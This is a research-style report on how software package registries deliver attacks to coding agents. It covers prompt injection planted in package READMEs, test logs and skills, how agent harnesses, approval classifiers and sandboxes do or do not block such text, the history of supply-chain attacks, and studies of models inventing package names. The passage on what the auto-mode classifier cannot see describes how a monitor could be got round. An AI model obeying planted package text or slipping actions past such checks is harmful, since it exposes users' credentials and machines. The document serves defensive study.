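# Software package registries as a delivery channel for attacks on coding agents

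## Package registries and what a coding agent takes from them

A package registry is a public service where anyone can publish reusable software as a named package. JavaScript has npm, Python has PyPI, Rust has crates.io and Java has Maven Central. Most programs need the same things (parsing dates, talking to a database, drawing a chart), and someone has usually published code for them already. A package manager, such as npm, pip or cargo, is the program on the developer's machine that finds a package in the registry by name, downloads it and installs it. The name npm refers to both a registry and its package manager.

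Attackers have used package registries to attack human developers for years. Coding agents are language models that complete software tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. They now install packages too, and since 2025 people have published some packages with agents in mind.

Package registries are large and open. PyPI (2026) reported over 700,000 projects and over a million users in January 2026. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and more than 3.9 million published files during the previous year. This works out to roughly 350 projects and over 10,000 files a day, far more than any staff could read before release.

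### One install, many authors

A dependency is a package that another piece of software needs, and it often has dependencies of its own. Developers list the direct dependencies in a file called a manifest. The package manager finds the rest and installs everything.

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, resolved the full list for 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems. The average Maven project declared 5.4 packages and pulled in another 74.9. For npm the figures were 30.9 and 52.8, and for PyPI 4.2 and 6.1. The study's main measure is an amplification factor for each project $p$:

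$$\alpha(p) = \frac{|D_{transitive}(p)|}{\max(|D_{direct}(p)|, 1)}$$

The numerator counts the packages that arrive indirectly and the denominator counts the declared ones (the 1 only avoids division by zero). The total number of packages is a better measure of how much strangers' code lands on the machine. Average totals are similar for npm (83.7) and Maven (80.3), although Maven's mean ratio is 24.7 and npm's is 4.3, because npm projects declare many more packages. Individual projects vary enormously around these averages, and the npm count includes tools that only a project's own developers need. Still, the totals are of the same order of magnitude as a 2019 finding, cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

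Some packages also carry an install script, which is code that the package manager runs during installation. *Lifecycle scripts*, part of the documentation for the JavaScript package manager Bun, describes these scripts as "arbitrary shell commands". They have a legitimate use, since packages with parts written in a lower-level language often need to build or fetch a version for the user's machine. Bun runs them only for packages on an allow list, and npm now blocks dependencies' scripts unless the project has approved them. Blocking these scripts stops a package from running code during installation, but the package's code still runs later, when a program loads it.

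### An agent sets up a project

Bagmar and Saraf gave their agents a routine job. The user has just cloned a project (copied it from a site such as GitHub) and asks the agent to read the files, install the dependencies and import the main module to check that it works.

The agent doing this has two parts. The model produces text, including the commands it proposes to run. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools and decides which commands need approval. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, describe the cycle as observe, reason, act: the agent takes in its surroundings, plans a step, carries it out and looks again. Whatever it takes in joins the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next step. With a test run added at the end, the job goes like this:

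1. The agent reads the README, the project's introductory document, which usually contains the installation commands. The harness may also load an agent instruction file, a project file such as CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules that serves as standing guidance. The project's own authors wrote all of this. Package authors have contributed nothing yet, unless the project includes copies of their code.
2. It takes package names from the README or the manifest. An entry can fix an exact version, allow a range of versions, or point to a different registry altogether.
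3. It asks the registry for those names. The package manager fetches metadata, and the agent may open a package's registry page to check a version or see how to use it. Here the first text by package authors enters the context: the short description, the README on the registry page, a notice that a version is obsolete.
4. It installs the packages and reads what the package manager prints, including warnings and any output from install scripts. The packages' source files are now on disk, comments included, and the agent may open them to find out how a function behaves.
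5. It imports the module and runs the tests. Package code is now running, and its error messages, warnings and log lines come back as output. The agent has to read these closely, because failures are what it must fix. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, deliberately used this channel in May 2026 to address coding agents.

By the last step, the agent's context can include text written by the maintainers of any package in the dependency tree. The average npm project in Arafat's sample has eighty-odd packages, of which the project's developers chose about thirty. Any of the eighty-odd might print a line into the test log.

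Some package text is meant to guide agents. TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, offers a tool for shipping "skills", which are written procedures for agents, inside npm packages. TanStack's *Agent skills in npm* explains that compatible agents then find the skills among the installed files. In October 2026, TanStack's *Agent Skills Registry* listed 523 such packages with 1,676 skills, including a library with about 141 million downloads a month. *Library Agent Skills* proposes a standard folder for skills in Python and JavaScript packages.

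Instruction files are also spreading at the project level. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found them in 12.42% of the repositories it examined for PyPI packages, 3.11% for npm and 40.54% for NuGet, the .NET registry, though the NuGet figure rests on only 74 repositories. A harness designer therefore can't just treat nothing in a package or repository as guidance, because quite a lot of it is useful guidance.

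### Why package text can work as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, an agent reads material containing text that it treats as an instruction from its user. Whoever writes the text needs no access to the agent and only has to publish it where the agent will come across it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Web developers solved this with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the user's input separately, so that it can never interpret the input as a command. A language model does not separate commands from data in this way. It receives the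 user's request, the README and the test log as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next token from everything so far.

Developers can label the parts of that sequence and train models to rank the user's words above text that merely looks like an instruction. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But they add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so the protection is probabilistic, and David C thinks it may never be complete. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that outsiders can trick into misusing its privileges, and using ordinary non-AI controls to limit what it can do.

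Project setup makes the problem worse in a way the SQL comparison doesn't cover. When a user asks an agent to set up a project, the commands in the README are data, but the user wants the agent to follow them. An agent that ignored every instruction it found in data would be unable to finish the job. Kao and colleagues call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma, in which agents treat project documentation as trusted guidance, so a planted step in an installation guide looks like any other step. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and that judgment is much harder to reduce to a mechanical rule.

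David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. This is a good rule for an assistant that reads email from strangers. But a coding agent that followed it literally would lose the ability to run commands, which its job requires, once it had read a stranger's README.

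### Three routes to harm

A registry can harm an agent's user when the agent chooses a bad package, when the agent obeys text in a package, or when a package's code runs and reaches the agent's tools. Each of these routes used to involve a person at some point, though that person was not always watching closely.

A coding agent can choose a bad package by using a misspelt name, a name the model made up, an untrusted registry or a version with known vulnerabilities. For an install to be secure, Bagmar and Saraf require the package to be authentic (from a trusted registry), intended (with the name the developer needs) and safe (a version with no known unpatched vulnerability). They found that no current agent workflow verifies any of these conditions.

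Before pressing enter, a developer might notice an odd spelling or a strange web address. This check probably never gave much protection. Bagmar and Saraf ran no human comparison group and present their claim as about mechanism, not rates. They also point to sklearn, an obsolete placeholder on PyPI whose page tells visitors to install scikit-learn instead. It was downloaded about 1.77 million times in 30 days in mid-2026. Automated builds presumably account for many of those downloads, but at some point people wrote the wrong name and nobody corrected it.

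Obeying package text is different, because the package itself may contain no malicious code. The text does harm by getting the agent to misuse its own tools. With a human developer, the text could only persuade them to copy a command and run it. The evidence for human vigilance is poor here too. In a study by Kao and colleagues, none of the 15 participants detected the instructions planted in documentation, though that is a small sample. Developers were probably protected from a stray line in a test log mostly because nobody read it, or had any reason to act on it if they did, whereas an agent reads the log in order to act on it.

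Package code can generally do whatever the user who runs it can do. This was true long before coding agents, and the only point at which a person paused was earlier, when deciding whether to install the package. Bagmar and Saraf's three conditions do little to help if an attacker has taken over a legitimate package, because the new release has the right name, comes from the right registry and has no known flaw until someone reports one.

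Coding agents increase what code from a malicious package can reach. Bagmar and Saraf note that the agent's process inherits the developer's whole environment, including API keys, cloud credentials and Git configuration. The machine also holds the agent's settings, its instruction files and the agent program, which is often already signed in. Before agents, using a developer's tools required either code written for that purpose or a person typing the next command. An agent with approvals switched off can use them without anyone typing commands, and a changed instruction file can affect later sessions without anyone rereading it.

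### What the harness lets through

Approval settings determine how often a coding agent waits for a person's approval, and they vary widely between products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Other modes accept file edits without asking, restrict the agent to planning, refuse anything not approved in advance, or skip nearly all checks.

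According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in recent versions start in a separate "auto" mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. By default, the classifier blocks commands that download code and run it directly, as well as changes that point a registry address at an unsuitable outside host. It allows the agent to install dependencies declared in the project's manifest or lock file (a lock file records exact versions). The agent could hardly be useful without this allowance, but it leaves a gap on the first route, because a bad name already in the manifest counts as a declared dependency.

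The classifier gives more protection against text that the agent reads and obeys. In the requests that Claude Code sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's commands, but not the results from files, web pages or tools. An attacker therefore cannot use a line in a test log to influence the classifier directly, and has to get the agent to propose a command that looks acceptable by itself.

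OpenAI's agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a local default in which commands can write only inside the project's workspace and have no network access, so the agent has to ask before fetching a package. The sandbox also keeps existing folders of agent settings in the workspace read-only, which can help stop package code from altering them. It covers only commands that Codex runs, so it doesn't protect a developer who installs the same package from an ordinary terminal.

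The cloud version of Codex installs dependencies in a setup phase with network access, then runs the agent offline by default. It makes user-configured secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. Removing them protects them from an agent misled by text in a package, but not from code that runs during installation.

Asking the user for permission also helps only if the user checks what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what an agent proposes is presumably fine. But a prompt before installation usually shows only a command and perhaps some package names, and the user has to spot the bad package among dozens of good ones. Many users turn the prompts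 off. Bagmar and Saraf ran three of their four harnesses with settings that execute commands without a per-command check. They found that the same model could catch an attack in one harness and install it in another.

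## The record of registry attacks on human developers

For years before coding agents existed, attackers published malicious packages and developers installed them. Any claim that agents make registries more dangerous has to be judged against that record, which consists of a few experiments, some measurements of the dependency network and a long series of incident reports.

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) gives the most complete classification of the methods. It reviews 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, and arranges 107 attack vectors in a tree. The root is the attacker's goal, which is to put malicious code in an open-source package that other people download and run. An attacker can do this by creating and advertising a new malicious package, by publishing one whose name people confuse with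 a legitimate package's, or by subverting a legitimate package. The last branch is by far the largest, because attackers can target a package's source code, build process, maintainers or distribution channel.

The taxonomy links its vectors to 94 real cases. These are "incidents" in the abstract but "attacks or vulnerabilities" in the results section, so some may be flaws that nobody exploited. The same team's update, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), has 117 vectors. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each vector. The team also surveyed 134 developers. For every main type of attack except newly built malicious packages, most didn't know whether they had any protection.

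### Names that people get wrong

Typosquatting means publishing a package under a name easily mistaken for a popular one. For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested how well this works by uploading about 200 harmless packages with misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby. During installation, each package ran a small program that sent basic information about the machine to a university server and printed a warning that the user had probably installed the wrong package.

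The packages ran 45,334 times on 17,289 hosts between early November 2015 and late January 2016, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Bagmar and Saraf give the period as two weeks, but Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, describes two phases that together lasted roughly two months. Using the shorter period would overstate the daily rate about fourfold. PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. These differences may reflect the registries' popularity or their users' habits. Edge reports that 43% of the installations ran with administrator rights, while Help Net Security reports about half.

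Tschacher's count of hosts is better evidence than a download count, because his server received a report from a machine only if the code had run there. It doesn't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many correct installs took place over the same period. It also counts hosts rather than people. Roughly a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could match to a hostname belonged to Amazon's cloud, where the installer was probably often an automated job repeating somebody's earlier mistake. Some package names in the second phase were wrong names that people had already tried on machines in the first, which presumably raised the count.

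Very few people visited the page that the warning linked to. Help Net Security concludes from this that most users never noticed anything suspicious, but a developer could have read the warning and corrected the name without following the link. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people used to catch wrong names by reading carefully, and the warning appeared only once the code was running.

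Tschacher found no malicious packages exploiting typos at the time, only several that warned visitors about their mistake, but attackers soon began publishing malicious ones. *Further analysis of PyPI typosquatting* (Edge, 2020) describes a study by John Speed Meyers and Bentz Tozer that started from actual attacks on PyPI users between 2017 and 2020.

### The right name from the wrong registry

Dependency confusion causes a package manager to install a public package in place of a private one with the same name, even when nobody misspells the name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and refer to them by name alone. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, an attacker can publish a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, which the company then installs. Willison (2021) points out that if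 a developer configures pip to use an additional registry, pip checks both registries and installs the highest version it finds.

The security researcher Alex Birsan drew wide attention to dependency confusion in February 2021. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that Birsan used it to get into 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. Hasnain's *Dependency Confusion* (2021) quotes Birsan's conclusion that claiming valid internal names was "a nearly sure-fire method" of entering the networks of some of the biggest technology companies. The causes ranged from one-off mistakes on developers' machines to badly configured build servers. The "nearly sure-fire" claim is hard to check without a count of failed attempts.

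The package managers were working as configured. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, attributes the problem to configuration and notes that organisations had to repair their own projects one by one. Some could easily be missed, and nearly two years later the same problem affected PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

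PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project hosted in its own registry. Somebody published a different package under the same name on PyPI, and from December 25 to 30, 2022, pip installed that one instead for Linux users of the nightly builds. PyTorch (2022) reported that the package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. According to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but affected users had no way to confirm the deletion.

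According to PyTorch's notice, stable releases were unaffected, and the malicious program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Bagmar and Saraf describe the theft more broadly, writing that the package stole from "anyone who ran the standard install". Because installing the package did not by itself run the program, the number of installations overstates the number of thefts. Blocking install scripts would not have prevented the thefts, since the harmful code didn't need one.

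### Taking over a legitimate package

Most installs presumably use the correct name and registry. An attacker can target these installs through maintainer compromise, which means taking over the account, token or build process of someone who publishes a legitimate package.

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, measured how far one such takeover could spread. They built a graph of 676,539 npm packages from data up to April 2018. The reach of a package $p$, written $PR(p)$, is the set of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. Reading the same graph in the other direction gives the packages that a person implicitly trusts by installing $p$:

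$$ITP(p) = \{\,q : p \in PR(q)\,\}$$

The 79 packages and 39 maintainers that Bagmar and Saraf cite are averages from this study. The average package declared only 2.8 direct dependencies (up from 1.3 in 2011), so nearly all of the trust was in indirect dependencies.

The study gives an average of about 80 trusted packages and an average reach of about 230. Over the same packages, the two averages must be equal, because each dependent pair adds one to the trusted set of one package and one to the reach of the other. The study therefore presumably averaged over different sets. It also found that each of the five packages with the greatest reach affected more than 134,000 others, and that 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry.

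A malicious release usually harms fewer projects than it could reach. A project that locks its dependencies to exact versions doesn't receive the release until someone updates those versions, and by then the registry may have removed it.

In the event-stream incident of 2018, an attacker posing as a maintainer used social engineering to take over a popular npm package, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. On September 9, the attacker added a dependency containing malicious code. It went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user reported a strange-looking dependency, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counts 8 million downloads during that time.

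The malicious code targeted one application, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. It worked only when Copay's developers built a release, and the resulting application then stole keys from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm found that the payload had no effect in any other environment. So 8 million downloads led to one affected application, though that application had its own users. The attacker also didn't need an especially central package, since Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 others with at least as much reach as event-stream. Developers learned from the attack that the right to publish a package can pass to a stranger, and that the people who depend on the package may not hear about it.

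In December 2024 an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python package, through its build process. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, report that malicious releases were available for over 12 hours and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing, in which an approved build service publishes with short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. But the attacker tampered with a cache that the build used, so the approved service itself published the malicious versions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces a second round of releases to an old token that nobody had revoked.

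Investigators used provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package, to tell the two rounds apart. The first malicious releases had records pointing to the project's normal build, so the malicious code must have entered through the source or during the build. The second round had no such records and no matching activity in the source repository. A provenance check before installation would have passed the first round of malicious releases.

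In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm used stolen credentials and install scripts to spread by itself. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for an npm token. If it found one, it copied itself into the 20 most popular packages it could modify with that token and published new versions, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025). The worm also stole GitHub tokens and keys for cloud services, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

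Reports disagree about the size of the first Shai-Hulud worm. Krebs on Security counted at least 187 packages on September 16, while CISA gave a figure of over 500, as did GitHub, which runs npm, in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. Kaspersky (2025) found 530 versions of 190 packages, so the larger figure probably counts versions, though even Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, wrote of over 500 packages. If so, the worm did nearly all of its spreading within about two days, since Eriksen dated the first altered package to September 14. *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025), from Datadog Security Labs, counts 796 unique packages for the second Shai-Hulud worm of November 2025, which should be compared with the figure of 190 for the first. Later worms, including Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, also reached coding agents' tools and settings.

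People had warned of such a worm before it appeared. Tschacher's 2016 blog post *What other package managers are vulnerable to typo squatting attacks?* described typosquatting as potentially "wormable". Saccone warned in *npm hydra worm disclosure* that a single malicious package could spread itself across most of npm very quickly. The worm depended on npm accepting new versions from a stolen token with no person involved. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver told Krebs on Security that registries should immediately require explicit human consent for every release.

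### When the maintainer is the source of harm

Outsiders carried out all of the attacks above, but in 2022 some maintainers sabotaged their own packages. In January Marak Squires, who maintained the npm packages colors and faker, published a version of colors with an endless loop that printed gibberish and a version of faker with the working code removed. He had earlier complained publicly about large companies relying on unpaid work. In March the maintainer of node-ipc, another npm package, protested against Russia's invasion of Ukraine by publishing versions that overwrote files on computers whose internet addresses appeared to be in Russia or Belarus.

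The packages' maintainers published these releases from their own accounts, so stronger passwords or short-lived credentials would not have stopped them, and a provenance record would have been accurate. Ladisa and colleagues excluded insiders from their taxonomy, so none of its 107 vectors describes a maintainer who attacks the package's users. The omission matters more now than in 2022, because the jqwik maintainer who used test output to address coding agents in May 2026 was also publishing a legitimate package.

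Developers noticed the colors release at once because it broke programs and printed gibberish. Protesters generally want people to notice, but a maintainer who wanted to do damage quietly would have had the same access and no reason to draw attention to it. The 2022 cases are therefore a poor guide to how long quiet sabotage would take to discover.

### What the numbers can support

Download counts are the figures most often cited for these incidents, but they are among the least reliable. They include every download from the registry, whether by a developer, a mirror (a copy of the registry kept elsewhere), a build server that reinstalls the same packages many times a day, or a security scanner that inspects new releases. Automated systems could easily account for most downloads of an obscure new package. The count can also be too low, because a company that keeps its own mirror may download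 a package once and install it on hundreds of computers.

Incident lists contain only the attacks that somebody caught. GitHub reports that it scans every package version published on npm for malware, and that hundreds of the more than 30,000 packages published each day contain malicious code. That would be about one or two in every hundred, and it presumably leaves out whatever the scanner and its human reviewers miss. PyPI reports that most of the abuse it sees has nothing like the impact of an attack on a widely used project. So event-stream and Shai-Hulud are unusual cases that became famous for their size or ingenuity, and a typical malicious package probably reaches very few people.

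The event-stream attack lasted two and a half months and the torchtriton attack about five days, while people noticed Shai-Hulud in under a day. Detection may well have improved, but the attacks also differed in how easy they were to notice. Shai-Hulud was a worm that published hundreds of package versions and posted stolen credentials in public, whereas event-stream's code did nothing on almost every machine it reached. An equally quiet attack launched in 2025 might still be running undetected and so be missing from the list.

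### Weaknesses older than coding agents

Anyone can take any unclaimed name on the main registries, and this is hard to restrict without blocking honest publishers. In the comments on the 2016 article by Edge, one reader suggested using a standard phonetic code to refuse new packages whose names sound like existing ones. Another replied that the names of PyPI's more than 85,000 packages produced only 6,734 different codes. The experts whom Ladisa and colleagues surveyed were lukewarm about registering lookalike names in advance as a defense. Two of them thought it would be hard to enforce fully, partly because related packages often have good reason to use similar names.

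A developer who checks every direct dependency still relies on the later decisions of each maintainer, and an event-stream maintainer used that position to add a malicious package as a dependency. Zimmermann and colleagues note that JavaScript doesn't separate privileges between packages, so even a tiny helper deep in the dependency tree can do whatever the whole application can. They estimate that vetting about 140 of more than 150,000 maintainers could halve the risk from compromised accounts. This offers a promising place to start, although event-stream's attacker became a maintainer rather than compromising an existing maintainer's account.

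Package managers have long run code from packages during installation. CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) lists event-stream as an earlier abuse of install scripts, but npm's report doesn't support this, since it describes code that acted during Copay's release build. Torchtriton's code ran only when the package was imported. Attackers therefore don't need install scripts, but the scripts make attacks faster because the victim only has to install the package, not use it. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that malware like Shai-Hulud compromises any npm user who installs an infected package. On a maintainer's computer, the token it needs to spread further may be stored on the same disk.

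## Measurements of the packages that models choose

Tschacher tested names that people mistype. Language models also get package names wrong, sometimes recommending plausible-sounding packages that have never existed. An invented name is harmless until somebody registers it, but an attacker who finds one can publish malware under it and wait for a model to recommend it to someone else. The software developer Nesbitt recounts that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, while the two were discussing registries' logs of requests for missing packages. Nesbitt posted the word on Mastodon and it caught on.

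Estimates of how often models invent package names range from almost never to about one name in four. Most of the variation seems to come from which models the researchers tested, what they asked the models for and what they counted.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models programming questions. Half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript, and two in Python only. Each model answered 19,200 questions per language, which produced 576,000 code samples in total.

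It is surprisingly hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs. An import statement names a module, and a module can have a different name from its package (programs that use scikit-learn import "sklearn", for instance). The team searched each answer for installation commands, but got most of the names by asking. They showed each model its own code and asked which packages it required, and separately asked which packages would help with the original question. Then they looked up every name in lists of everything on PyPI and npm in January 2024, and calculated

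$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{names that did not exist}}{\text{all names the model gave}}$$

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The share of code samples with at least one invented name could be well above or well below 19.7%, because each sample contained nearly four names on average and the invented ones may have been spread across many samples or concentrated in a few.

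The rate also varied widely between models. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open models. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the best open model had a rate of 13.63%. Invented names in installation commands are the most direct danger, because an agent runs the commands it writes. GPT-4 Turbo produced only 52 such names in about 19,200 Python samples.

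An attacker needs an invented name that models will produce again. To measure how often names recur, the team took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and reran each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. So some invented names are random errors, while others are errors that a model repeats reliably. Restricting the models to their most probable words did not lower the rate of invented names, which makes sense if the wrong name is itself the most probable one.

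The models invented 205,474 distinct names, and the large majority came from only one model each. Few were misspellings. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and almost half were at least six characters away, so a defense that looks for near-misses of popular names would catch only a small part of them. Another 8.7% of the Python names belonged to real npm packages. Only 0.17% belonged to packages that had been removed from PyPI, though the team had expected many to.

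The team also tried three remedies on two open models. Retrieval adds statements about real packages that might suit the question to the prompt. In self-checking, the team asked the model whether its names were valid, and had it answer again (up to five times) if it rejected one. Fine-tuning means training the model further, in this case on answers without invented names. The share of names that did not exist changed as follows:

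| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which accepted nearly every name as valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented names by far the most, but it made the models worse at coding. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, DeepSeek's share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Few developers would accept a drop as large as DeepSeek's in exchange for fewer invented names. Retrieval looks more practical, though more than a tenth of the names were still wrong.

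### The same questions in 2026

These models are now several generations old, so their rates are out of date. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names did not exist, and 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, invented 4.80% of its names, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for this model.

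Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are at the level of the commercial models of 2024, but the two studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking models to list packages, whereas Churilov took names from the installation commands and import statements in the answers, which gave less than one name per answer on average. Asking a model which packages "would be useful" presumably leads to more guesses. The 3.59% that Churilov uses as the best result of 2024 is also a Python figure, and the five newer models had Python rates of 4.38% to 5.95%. Comparing the two studies therefore can't show whether commercial models improved. The five models also aren't all top of the range, since Bagmar and Saraf class Sonnet 4.6 as mid-tier, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as economy models.

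Small decisions about counting can change these rates a lot. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Most of these were correct import statements whose module name differs from the package name.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a similar example. Eight models had an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python, but it would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as hallucinations. Even the lower figure is far above Churilov's, probably because the eight include some very small models. One with 1.5 billion parameters, presumably far fewer than current commercial models have, invented nearly half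 of the packages it named. Retrieval reduced the average from 24.7% to 11.5%.

At the other extreme, *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) reports a hallucination rate near zero for six models on 189 realistic Python tasks. To study invented names, the researchers also used 100 stress-test prompts, including some that asked for a made-up library by name. Churilov's rates also varied with the questions. They were 2.28% and 3.10% on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and 4.79% and 5.44% on the two sets that a model had written.

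Krishna and Galinkin (2025) found that models with better scores on a coding benchmark invented fewer package names, and Spracklen and colleagues had noticed the same pattern. A good model doing ordinary work with well-known libraries probably invents names very rarely. The risk should be higher for a weak model or an obscure task.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025), which took its prompts from real conversations with chatbots, found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes rather than inventing the same package. If that were always true, attackers would gain little from slopsquatting. But Churilov found that all five models invented 104 of the same names, out of 2,282 invented names in total. Both results can be true because the newer models in *WildCode Revisited* used only 403 distinct modules between them, and a sample that small could easily miss rare errors that many models share.

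A shared name is more useful to an attacker because one registration could reach the users of several companies' models. Slightly over half of the 104 names differ by one character from the name of a registered package, so checks for near-misses would catch a larger share of them than of the names from 2024. Outsiders also can't register all of them. When Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, the team replied that existing rules left 41 of the names open to registration.

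### When the agent can look a name up

Churilov's study tested models that answered from memory and did not include agents that can look things up. Most invented names should cause an agent little trouble, because the package manager returns an error saying that no such package exists, and the agent then looks for the right name.

Checking that a package exists before installing it blocks only names that nobody has registered, which could not yet have done any damage. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup succeeds and the installation goes ahead. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a shorter account of their study, Spracklen and colleagues call this the "illusion of verification". They add that an attacker can also write a convincing README and documentation, so a developer who looks further may still be fooled. They accept that retrieval and agents have made invented names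 much less common, but expect some to remain.

Bagmar and Saraf mainly studied project documentation that leads an agent to a bad package, but they also ran a small control in which the documentation named no package. The project's code imported Celery, a popular Python library for background jobs, and the agents had to work out what to install. All seven models inferred the right name in every run.

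That result is encouraging and fits the near-zero rate on realistic tasks, but it comes from one project and one package. Celery was also an easy package to get right, because it is well known and its module and package have the same name. A model could get Celery right every time and still invent a package name in one answer out of fifty, which is roughly what Churilov's rates imply. A harder control would use obscure libraries, or libraries whose module names differ from their package names.

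### Who registers and downloads invented packages

Slopsquatting also requires attackers to register the names that models invent. Churilov has unusually good evidence on this because of an accident. The list of names that all five models invented was public for about six months from April 30, 2026, while most of the other invented names remained unpublished. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case.

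Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were too small for Churilov to detect a rise to less than about 10%. At least one of the 25 new packages carried malware. Another was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the rest. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware. Attackers do sometimes hold names that models suggest, but in 2026 they were not registering them in bulk.

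*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, by the security researcher Lanyado, describes an older field test, which is also the best known. In its first round, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of 457 questions. Spracklen and colleagues remark that Lanyado's rates for GPT models are several times higher than their own. Part of that gap presumably arises because Lanyado's unit is the question, which counts if any one of the recommended names is wrong.

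Lanyado then put 2,500 questions in five programming languages to several models. Their answers repeatedly included one Python package name, a shortened name for the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Willison (2024), Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times over the next three months. Lanyado also published a dummy package for comparison, to account for downloads by security scanners. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* describes the 30,000 downloads as authentic based on this comparison.

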